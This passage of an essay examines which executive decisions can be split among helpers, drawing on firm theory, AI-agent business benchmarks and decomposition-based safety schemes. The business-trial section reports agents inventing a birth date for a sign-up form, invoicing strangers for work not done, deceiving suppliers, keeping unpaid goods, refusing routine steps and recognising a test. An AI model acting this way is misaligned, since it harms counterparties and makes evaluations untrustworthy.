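In the late 1970s the computer scientists Carver Mead and Lynn Conway simplified such rules enough for students to use them. In 1979 Conway's group collected 82 designs from 12 American universities over a computer network and had them manufactured within about a month. The designers and the factory's staff knew very little about each other's work.

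Three features made this possible, and Fiat's suppliers had none of them to the same degree. The foundry could write down nearly everything the designer needed. Software could find most rule violations before anyone paid for manufacturing. And the foundry used the same rules for many customers, so each new chip tested them again and gave the foundry a reason to correct them. Like the click in Simon's defective safe, the checking software lets a designer confirm that one part is right without reference to the rest of the factory.

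The interface between chip design and manufacturing has become harder to maintain as transistors have shrunk. Design rules have multiplied because the shapes around a wire now affect how well it prints, and foundries and their biggest customers work together on a new process years before it is ready. Even so, keeping design and manufacturing in one firm has not proved safer. Intel did both for decades and fell behind TSMC in manufacturing in the late 2010s.

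A technical improvement can also remove the interface between separate parts, as electronics did in cars. For a long time a bicycle maker could buy gear levers from one company and sprockets from another, because the rider found each gear by feel. In the mid-1980s the Japanese company Shimano began selling levers that clicked into place for each gear. These worked properly only if the lever, cable, gear mechanism and sprockets matched, so bicycle makers increasingly bought the whole set from Shimano. Firms that had specialised in one of these parts had little warning.

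### From engineering to strategy

Contractors in these industries could usually make parts to order, and often design them too. Companies struggled to give up the trade-offs between parts and the knowledge they needed to judge a supplier. But researchers did not pick these companies at random. Becker and Zirpoli chose Fiat partly because its swing from one extreme to the other was so unusual, and the 787 attracted attention because it went wrong. Companies that hand over integration work without trouble are less likely to be studied.

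A car or an airliner is also not a very close model of a strategy. In some ways engineering is harder to split, since an airliner has far more parts than a strategy has choices, and those parts physically constrain one another. If Van den Steen is right, a strategist may need to settle only a few core choices before other people can take over.

In other ways, engineers have an easier job than executives. They can weigh the seat against the fuel target in kilograms, but Barnard's executive has no common measure for profit and loyalty. Engineers also find out sooner when they are wrong, because they can test a prototype, as Fiat could before any customer drove the car. A company that divides the question of whether to enter India among a market researcher, a tax lawyer and a logistics firm has no equivalent test.

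## Whether limits found in human firms hold for AI systems

Fiat and its suppliers wanted different things, and the Dutch board members had to rely on memory. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might have neither problem. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised this objection with John Wentworth, who had argued against factored cognition because human groups have trouble dividing problems.

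### Colleagues who all want the same thing

Wei Dai argued that economic theories of the firm trace inefficiency to conflicting interests. A supplier pads its costs to get a better price, and a division head exaggerates a project to get a bigger budget. Without the conflict, most of the waste in these theories disappears, and it becomes hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist, since people could sell each other their work. Copies of one aligned AI system, meaning one that reliably pursues its users' goals, would have no such conflict. Their labour would also be so cheap that they could devote far more of it to explaining and checking than a human company can.

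Wentworth had studied the same theories but had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about twenty people, where nearly everyone seemed to want the company to succeed. In Wentworth's view, the hard part is credit assignment, which means working out what caused a good or bad result. Economists usually treat it as a question of whom to reward, but a group also needs the answer to decide what to do next. If the bakery changes its flour, prices and opening hours in the same month and profits fall, three perfectly loyal employees still have to find out which change was responsible.

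Another participant in the debate described a shared house whose residents spent hours every week of the early pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They switched to a system where residents could do as they liked, but estimated the risk they had taken and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price let each person see, in one number, the burden an outing put on the others. It wasn't meant to prevent cheating, since the residents trusted each other to report honestly.

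Wentworth also expected large trees of helpers to pass on persuasive mistakes. The tree in Ought's thought experiment has about 10,000 helpers on its second level. If one helper in 10,000 ignores its question and sends up an alarming but wrong answer, that level would produce roughly one such answer for every question the tree is asked. If the answer is gripping enough, each level passes it on until it reaches the top, even though everyone meant well.

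Wei Dai's summary of the economics is too strong. The members of Marschak and Radner's teams share a goal by definition and still lose money when they can't talk, and Garicano's hierarchy needs managers even though nobody in it shirks or lies. But Wentworth's start-ups are also weak evidence. Wentworth acknowledged that people who want their company to do well may still hide the weak points of their own proposals out of habit, so a friendly team doesn't isolate the effect of shared goals. Wentworth expected AI systems trained to imitate people to pick up the same habit.

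### Two divisions that agree

Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek published a model in 2008 that separates the two explanations, because it can change how far interests conflict and leave everything else alone. A company has two divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions, θ, and someone has to make a decision, *d*, for each division. The first division's profit is

π₁ = *K*₁ − (*d*₁ − θ₁)² − δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

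The second term is the cost of a decision that doesn't suit local conditions, and the third is the cost of decisions that don't match each other. The second division's profit has the same form. Each manager weights their own division's profit by λ and the other's by 1 − λ. When λ is 1, managers care only about their own division, and when it is ½, they care about both equally.

Suppose a clothing company sells winter coats in Norway, where customers want them 100 cm long, and in Spain, where they want 80 cm. Making two different lengths costs extra. If δ is 0.75, the company does best with coats of 92.5 cm in Norway and 87.5 cm in Spain. Two managers who know all this but care only about their own division will choose 94 cm and 86 cm, because each ignores the cost that a mismatch imposes on the other division.

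Headquarters could make both decisions, but it has to ask the managers what their customers want. If it believed whatever they told it, the Norwegian manager would do best to claim that Norwegians want coats of about 109 cm. Headquarters expects this, so in the model it treats the reports as rough hints and learns only that Norwegians want something fairly long. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that as coordination becomes more important, managers' reports to headquarters become less informative, while what they tell each other becomes more informative. Leaving the decisions to the divisions can therefore work better even when coordination matters a lot.

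When λ is ½, managers gain nothing by exaggerating, so they tell the truth, and the company gets coats of 92.5 cm and 87.5 cm whether headquarters or the divisions decide. This result supports Wei Dai's argument as strongly as a model can.

This depends on the managers being able to talk, however. If they agree completely but never talk, and tastes in the two countries vary independently and by the same amount, they lose a share *q*² of what they could have gained by adapting to their customers, as did the two bakery managers who never talked. Here *q* is 2δ/(1 + 2δ), so they lose 36% when δ is 0.75.

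One number from each manager is enough to recover all of it, because the model assumes everyone knows which number to send. Shared interests remove the reason to distort a message, but the sender may still not know what to put in it. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups for a shared success, and most of the groups still chose badly.

AI systems have an advantage that no human firm can match. A model that has read a file can be copied a hundred times, and every copy will have read it too, so dividing work among them loses no information. But these copies aren't context-limited, and the advantage lasts only until they start to learn different things. If one copy spends a week phoning hotels while another studies the freezer, they have to tell each other what they found, much as two people would.

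### One agent in charge of a start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a single AI agent can manage a whole business over a long period. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can search 19 tables of company records but can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. Customers fall into 26 groups with different tastes, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

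The simulator ties these decisions together. In simplified form, the number of potential customers who turn up from one group each day is, on average,

reputation × untapped market × season × social media reaction × demand × (advertising + word of mouth)

If slow customer support halves a company's reputation, the company gets half as much from each dollar of advertising, because the factors multiply. A marketing specialist who saw only the advertising accounts would notice the drop but not know its cause.

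Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than they started with.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
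| Grok 4.20 | none (bankrupt by day 59) | 3 of 3 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | not applicable |

The simple program beat every model. It never changes its prices or usage limits, spends its money on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. This looks like a strategy in Van den Steen's sense, with a few core choices that settle most of the others. But Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while each model had to learn about the market and run the company at the same time. The program was applying a tested formula, as a supermarket chain does when it opens its four-hundredth store. By a loose estimate, a perfect player could have made about $2.2 billion, much more than the program did.

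Several models made money for a while and then lost it. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through one run but couldn't keep the company profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was too cautious. It narrowed its plans early, cut spending and waited, and its best run ended with about $71,000.

The weakest models failed at simpler tasks. Three of them put less of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than random guessing would have. The strongest models were better at detail as well as at planning. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Competitors in this market are slower to copy improvements made for one group.

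Even the best of these agents worked with incomplete information. At the start of each simulated week, Chen and colleagues cleared the agent's record of what it had done, leaving only its instructions and a memory file it could edit. The company's records remained, so the agent could still look up any payment, but it kept its reasons for a decision only if it had written them down. With weekly clearing, an agent handed its work to a successor 71 times in a 500-day run.

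The experiment had no version without these handoffs, so nobody knows how much they hurt performance. They probably don't fully explain the poor results, because no model finished above its starting balance in 50-day runs either, which had only about seven handoffs. But 50 days may be too short for a new company to recover what it spends on finding customers. The software around the model also mattered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own programming tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day.

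Cash on the last day is also an odd measure of an executive's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420 and still came second among the models. The directors of a real company would also want to know what business remained after day 500.

### Conflicting advice from four executives

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate test, also named CEO-Bench, that is closer to Barnard's picture of the job. The model acts as the chief executive of a company with several business units and decides how much capital to move between them. Four other executives give advice, and each has information the others lack. The finance chief may know that lenders have become stricter, the technology chief that computer systems are near their limit, the operations chief that a factory is fragile, and the marketing chief that an opportunity is about to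 close. Each recommendation makes sense given what that executive knows, but the company can't follow all four.

A program scores each plan out of 100 on whether it takes account of all the advisers, is as bold as the situation requires, reflects lessons from earlier rounds, and stays within the company's constraints.

| Model | Advisers | Boldness | History | Constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
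| Gemma-4-27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.8 |
| Nemotron-9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.9 |

All five models were better at producing a permissible plan than at judging how bold to be. They typically made mistakes that human executives also make, such as adopting one adviser's view and neglecting the rest, playing safe when the signals were unclear, or forgetting lessons from earlier rounds.

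Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more with conflicting views act less decisively. The averages don't show this trade-off, since the two models that scored highest on taking account of the advisers also scored highest on boldness. However, the boldness score rewards boldness that suits the situation rather than boldness as such.

These results are weak evidence because the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and each tried only 13 scenarios, once each. Nemotron-9B scored 86 on the scenarios meant to be hardest and 59 on the easy ones, and Qwen-Plus showed a similar gap. Dai and colleagues suggest that extreme conflicts may give clearer signals, but with so few scenarios the gap could easily be due to chance.

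The test also doesn't split the work. One model plays the chief executive and all four advisers in a single pass, so the chief executive always sees the finance chief's private information. Because no information is lost in handoffs, the test is useful for checking whether a model can integrate conflicting considerations. But the scoring program compares each plan with ranges that Dai and colleagues wrote down in advance. If some executive judgment can't be put into words, as Barnard thought, the program can't give credit for it.

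### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses, has moved from simulations to real money. In its latest test, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser, and its agent could create sub-agents to help. They opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 lost money. The figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up as follows:

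| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away because it took the rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. It asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Those refusals fit the view that responsibility can't be split off, since accepting terms commits the business. Gemini 4 Neon was more independent and twice made up a birth date to get through a sign-up form.

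Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses spent $1,711 and took in $698 from energy reports for building permits, printed funeral programmes and a few other things. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with the roughly 4% that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover the spending. So a good part of the loss may have come from unconvincing websites or unsuitable customers rather than from choices that didn't fit together.

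Three days is a very short time to run a business, and few human founders would be profitable by then. The test also doesn't show whether splitting the work helped, because every agent could use sub-agents.

An earlier trial went worse, showing that putting one model in charge of a whole business doesn't guarantee good judgment. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep.

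The longest-running measure of this kind is Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make money. The agent has to find and bargain with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and demands for refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three newer models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, so the balances don't measure only sound management.

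Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model ends with about a quarter of that. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI agent that runs a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. Both assessments could be right, because running an office machine with regular customers involves fewer decisions than a year of bargaining with dishonest suppliers.

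Claude Fable 5.2, which made nearly all the sales in the real-money test, came only twelfth in the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says the model had read the paper about the test and recognised that it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it suspected a set-up, and it was partly right, because the test does include such tricks. It also ordered in small quantities and missed the wholesale prices, though the suspicion may not have caused this. A model that detects a simulation may manage a business differently than it would in the real world, which is a reason to read all of these simulated results with some care.

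### One agent or several

The business trials each put one agent in charge, so evidence about splitting has to come from more ordinary tasks. In late 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts that agents work on in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

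Simon would have expected teams to help on some tasks and hurt on others, depending on how strongly a task's parts affect each other. Kim and colleagues also found that teams brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could get more than about 45% of a task right. If that holds as models improve, splitting will help on fewer tasks. Errors multiplied about 17 times when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed the results, but about four times when a coordinator reviewed them.

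Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that design their own teams of agents. For each question, these systems decide which agents to create, give each a role and pass messages between them. The researchers compared them with a single model that answers the question five times and takes the majority answer. They used up to four models, on hard science and mathematics questions, software repairs, and research that requires searching through many documents. The single model generally did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where teams built from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

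Most of those tasks might not suit a team, so Jwalapuram and colleagues made a task that does. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by several investors, and the solver has to work out which investor could first have reached a given profit. Suppose one investor has already made $50 and needs a total profit of $150. She still holds ten shares that cost $40 each, so she needs the price to reach $50. The solver has to find the first day it did, do the same for every other investor, and compare the dates.

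The automatic systems still did worse than the single model. Jwalapuram and colleagues designed another team by hand. One agent reads the question and sets out what must be answered. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations, and ordinary code compares the answers. This team did better than all the automatic systems, and with every model except the older GPT-4o it gave better value than the single model.

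The automatic systems had failed at dividing up the work. They created agents with overlapping roles, used much the same arrangement for very different tasks, and often did little more than ask one model several times. The human designers knew where to divide the problem because they had written it so that no investor's result depends on another's until the final comparison. The designers of MAKER had the same advantage with the Towers of Hanoi, but a company deciding whether to enter India has no designer to tell it which questions are independent.

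A single agent that sees everything can also fail to fit things together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on what goes wrong with AI agents, describes a test in which models plan trips of several days. GPT-4 met all the requirements in only 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual requirements far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and models combined with separate programs that check the plan reached about 65%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is a small version of the bakery's problem within a single agent, and splitting off the checking helped more than a better planner did.

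Albayaydh and colleagues also conclude that the effort of coordinating several agents often cancels out the benefit of using them. Only two of the 27 papers they reviewed are mainly about coordination, so their conclusion adds little to the two direct comparisons.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives the same strategic task to both a single fully informed system and a team whose members each see only a part. Chen and colleagues gave a strategic task to a single agent, which kept forgetting the reasons for its decisions, and they did not test a team. Kim and colleagues and Jwalapuram and colleagues tested teams, but on tasks whose answers a program can check. A program can also check the answers to Tran and Kiela's factual questions and Anchan and Sen's ledger tasks.

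Jwalapuram and colleagues' results also show why it would be hard to make such a comparison fair. A team that has to divide the work itself could lose to the single system even if a team with expert-drawn boundaries would win. The expert could find those boundaries by trying different ones in a simulator, much as Chen and colleagues tried different settings for their simple program. If the team then won, its advantage might come from the expert's view of the whole company rather than from splitting the work.

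## Which executive judgments remain, and how to recognise one

Until someone runs that comparison, no experiment can settle which executive work has to stay whole. But the outsourcing cases, the group experiments and the economic models suggest that such work has three features: the best answer depends on choices that are still open elsewhere, nobody can say beforehand which facts will matter, and a bad answer looks fine to anyone without the full context. Most of what executives do lacks at least one of these. The work that comes closest to having all three is deciding what the problem is, choosing a direction, dividing money between parts of the organisation, and noticing when the plan is no longer right.

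### Four tests for a piece of work

A manager who is thinking of handing out a piece of work can ask four questions about it:

1. Does its best answer depend on other open choices? The manager can list the large decisions the organisation hasn't made yet and ask whether the advice would change if one of them went the other way. Settled decisions don't count, because the manager can state them in the brief.
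2. Can someone name in advance what matters? One way to find out is to show the brief to a person who knows the whole situation and ask whether anything missing from it would change the answer.
3. Can someone check the result without the full context? The check also has to come early enough to be useful. A chip designer's software finds most errors before manufacturing starts, but a plan for entering India may take five years to fail.
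4. Must a particular person answer for it? If the law, the owners or the people affected would not accept "our consultants decided that", the answer is yes.

One bad answer to the first three questions rarely rules out splitting, because the manager can put interacting choices in the same brief or let the helper read the files and ask around. An easy, reliable check makes up for many other problems, because the organisation can throw away bad results and try again. Splitting causes trouble when all three answers are bad, because the helper lacks something important and nobody will find out in time.

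The bakery owner would probably have failed the first test, because someone who hasn't noticed that the contract affects the oven won't think to ask about it. So the tests are better for checking a proposed split than for finding a good one. Nobody has tried them on a sample of real decisions, so the answers below are judgments, and some would differ from company to company.

| Work | Depends on other open choices? | Can someone name in advance what matters? | Can someone check it without full context? | Must a particular person answer for it? |
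|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | Little | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Budgeting within a set plan | Little | Yes | Yes | Only for the approval |
| Framing the problem | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drawing the boundaries between subtasks | Yes | Only for familiar work | Only for familiar work | No |
| Choosing the few guiding choices | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Dividing capital between units | Yes | Partly | Partly, after some years | Yes |
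| Settling conflicts between departments | Usually | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Noticing that the plan no longer fits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Senior appointments | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Answering to owners | Little | Mostly | Partly | Yes |

Market analysis is safe to split off, and so is budgeting once the plan is set. After head office has decided to open six shops, an accountant can work out the rent and wages for each one separately. Before that decision, the same budget depends on nearly everything else the company might do.

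Framing the problem is at the other extreme. The bakery owner asked whether to lease a second oven, but a different owner might have asked why the first oven was cold every afternoon. A helper could answer the lease question perfectly, and a checker could confirm every figure, without either noticing that it was the wrong question.

Several of the other rows contain work that splits easily. A recruiter can check a candidate's references without knowing the company's plans, but deciding whether the company needs a cautious finance chief requires knowing whether it is about to borrow heavily. Likewise, sales staff often see signs that a plan is failing before head office does, but it is harder to recognise that a lost customer, a late delivery and a resignation have the same cause.

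### Five sound reports on one bad acquisition

Suppose a company that sells scheduling software to hospitals can buy a smaller rival for $90 million. The chief executive asks five teams to report on the deal, and all five recommend it:

- Valuation: the rival's business is worth $75 million as it stands, and closing its office and moving the work to headquarters would save another $35 million.
- Legal review: no lawsuit or contract stands in the way, and the legal work will cost $1 million.
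- Technology review: the rival's software is sound, and connecting it to the buyer's will cost $5 million.
- Staff retention: bonuses totalling $4 million will keep nearly all the engineers who understand the software.
- Fit: the rival sells to small hospitals and the buyer to large ones, so each can sell to the other's customers, which is worth $6 million.

The chief executive adds up the figures and expects a gain of $16 million. But when the retention team asked the engineers whether a bonus would persuade them to stay, everyone involved assumed the office would remain open. The valuation team assumed the office would close. Suppose half the engineers would leave rather than move, and the existing business would be worth only $45 million without them.

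| $ million | The five reports added up | Keep the office | Close the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing business | 75 | 75 | 45 |
| Savings from closing the office | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Extra sales | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Legal work | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Connecting the software | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Retention bonuses | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Price | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Gain or loss | +16 | −19 | −10 |

The deal loses money whether the company closes the office or keeps it open. An auditor who checked each report separately might find nothing wrong, since closing the office would save $35 million and the bonuses would keep the engineers if it stayed open. Together, the reports seem to justify any price up to $106 million, but the company can follow only one plan, and the better one justifies no more than $80 million.

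The chief executive could fix this without reading everything by having each team answer twice, once for each plan. The ten answers would then add up correctly. If the company also had to decide whether to keep each of the rival's brand, product and sales force, there would be 16 plans and 80 answers, which is a lot for five human teams but not for AI helpers. So even this decision can be split well once someone has seen that it depends on the office.

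Someone still has to notice that the teams' assumptions conflict. A reader with all five full reports has a better chance of noticing than one who compares only lists of each team's assumptions. People seldom write down an assumption that nobody has questioned, so the retention team would probably not list "the office stays open". But the full valuation report includes the rent saved on the building where the engineers work, which would alert the reader to the conflict.

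### What chief executives say only they can do

A. G. Lafley, who became head of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2000, wrote an article in 2009 on the work that only a chief executive can do. According to CBS News' *HBR*, a summary of the article, Lafley thought other people could coach, communicate and solve problems, but only the chief executive could link the company with the outside world. He divided this work into four tasks: defining which parts of the outside world matter most, deciding which businesses to be in, balancing present profits against investment in the future, and shaping the company's values and standards.

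The first three closely match framing the problem, making the guiding choices and dividing capital. Values and standards have no row in the table, and the four tests don't handle them well, because values and standards depend as much on how an executive behaves as on what the executive decides. If employees see the chief executive protect a top salesman who lies to customers, they will learn more about the company's standards from that than from a memo about honesty.

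Lafley's grounds for the claim are open to question. He says the chief executive "alone experiences the meaningful outside at an enterprise level" (quoted in Belludi 2009, *How to Think and Perform like a CEO*), but the chief executives Porter and Nohria followed spent only 3% of their meeting time with customers, so sales staff surely see more of that part of the outside. The chief executive differs in having a reason to combine what the sales staff, the lenders and the regulators each say. An article in strategy+business warns that companies that neglect this kind of thinking follow the "parochial ideas and priorities" of their separate units. It also advises chief executives to develop the habit in other people, which suggests that one person need not do all of it.

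Lafley's own company didn't leave it to one person. *Instituting a company-wide strategic conversation at Procter & Gamble*, which Lafley wrote with the consultant Roger Martin, describes reviews in which top managers and the head of each business discussed five choices: what the business aspired to, where it would compete, how it would win, what capabilities it needed and what management systems would support them. This short list fits Van den Steen's idea that a small core of choices can guide the rest, although each of the five covers many smaller decisions.

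Lafley also observed that the outside world changes "sometimes very fast, and often unpredictably" (quoted in Shambora, 2009). Nobody can therefore write a complete list of what to watch for, which makes it hard to delegate the job of noticing when the plan no longer fits. But chief executives can attend to the outside world only if they have delegated much of their other work. The business school IMD advises them to spend much of their time on external matters only when a strong team is running internal operations.

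These lists come from people with long experience of the job, but they are weak evidence that nobody else could do it. Chief executives have an interest in thinking their work indispensable, and few have watched someone else try to do it with the same information.

### What AI laboratories still leave to people

AI companies now hand much of their research and coding to AI systems, so the work their staff have kept is a rough guide to what is hard to hand over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's employees get broader assignments as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reported that people still had to give its model, Claude, a goal but no longer a method,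 and that Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals.

In one project, agents built on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could check each idea without knowing why Anthropic cared about the question. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

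Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring whether a model can notice that a plan no longer fits. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. The increase shows that Claude is improving at one of the judgments people have kept for themselves, but not that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

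In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rated how much of the company's research and development was led by AI. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report from a Chinese business outlet. In work that counted as led by Claude, a person still set a broad goal, supervised, checked the work and made the final decision. None of the work was fully autonomous, and Anthropic conceded that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

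In the report's example, a data pipeline fails overnight. An engineer can give Claude the failure report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then reads the logs, finds the cause, tests a repair and runs the pipeline again. The engineer doesn't have to say in advance what matters, because Claude can look for it. Work that fails the second test may therefore need only a worker with access to the records, rather than a person.

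Google DeepMind's staff seem to stay more closely involved in the work. About 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. The other 12% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which includes work that people supervised and approved. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI can speed up a laboratory considerably even while people steer most of the changes.

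OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work. Agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Outsiders can check only some of this. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

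Even full disclosure would provide only indirect evidence about running an organisation, because researchers can often score an experiment the same day and rerun it with changes, while executives can seldom do this with a decision.

The reports also don't explain why people still set the direction of research. Claude may be poor at choosing goals even when it has all the relevant information, or it may lack information that senior staff picked up in meetings. The companies may also want people in charge regardless of what their models can do. Only the explanation about missing information bears directly on whether the work can be split, and nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the other two.

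### Where a human is needed

Eight of the ten kinds of work remain after market analysis and budgeting within a set plan. They don't all need a human.

| Work | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | A fully informed decision maker | The right question depends on the whole situation, and nobody has to sign it |
| Drawing the boundaries between subtasks | A fully informed decision maker, the first few times | Others can reuse boundaries that have worked |
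| Noticing that the plan no longer fits | A fully informed decision maker, with many people reporting signs | The signs are scattered, and their meaning depends on the plan |
| Settling conflicts between departments | A fully informed decision maker whose ruling both sides will follow | A human is necessary only if the departments won't accept an AI system's ruling or the law requires a person |
| Choosing the few guiding choices | A fully informed decision maker, and a human who can refuse | Directors answer for the company's direction |
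| Dividing capital between units | A fully informed decision maker, and a human who can refuse | Directors answer for large commitments of the owners' money |
| Senior appointments | A well-informed human | Someone must answer for the choice, and candidates will want to judge the person they would work for |
| Answering to owners | A human with a good understanding of the decisions | Owners need someone they can question, dismiss or sue |

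When a decision needs a human, it is because the law requires one or because other people would not otherwise accept the decision. Companies and legislators could change either condition. None of the evidence shows that only a human could work out the right answer, except perhaps where the answer depends on knowledge that Barnard thought nobody could put into words.

Today's AI systems may not do this work well even when they have the information. In CEO-Bench, models that could see all four advisers' private information still tended to side with one adviser, though the models were small or old.

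Fully informing an AI system also takes more than giving it every file. The bakery's owner knew that the head baker planned to leave in the spring, but this wasn't in the accounts. A system running the bakery would have to think to ask the baker about the spring, and the baker would have to be willing to tell it.

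## What follows for safety schemes that split work into parts

Decomposition-based safety schemes split work, or the checking of work, into parts small enough to oversee. Some safety researchers proposed them and hoped nobody would need to build anything much like an AI system that reads every file and works out what else to ask. If some executive decisions need a fully informed decision maker, these schemes have a problem, and its size depends on whether they split the work or the checking.

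Iterated amplification, AI services and process supervision all split the production of the work, while debate splits only the checking. Amplification trains a model on answers that people assemble from small subquestions, and each of Drexler's AI services does one bounded task.

### Process supervision

Developers often train AI systems on results, such as whether a program ran or a customer clicked. Ought (2022) argued for supervising the process instead, which works like this:

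1. Someone breaks a long task into short steps that each make sense alone.
2. People demonstrate each step or rate the system's attempts at it.
3. The system learns from those demonstrations and ratings, and never from how the whole task turned out.
4. It then chains the steps together, and people trust the result because they trust the steps.

One of Ought's examples is an AI adviser on business decisions. If developers trained it on outcomes, it would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. If they supervised its process, it would learn to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate them. Process supervision is attractive for executive work because the results of a strategy may take years to arrive, and an adviser rewarded for good-looking results may learn to fake them.

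*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in mathematics, supervising the steps of an AI system's reasoning can work better than supervising only its answers. A reader can usually judge a line of a proof from the lines before it, but a strategic step such as "Close the rival's office" is harder to judge because its value depends on steps not yet taken.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a related training method in which the system chooses its own steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to pick the action with the highest

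reward now + expected future rewards

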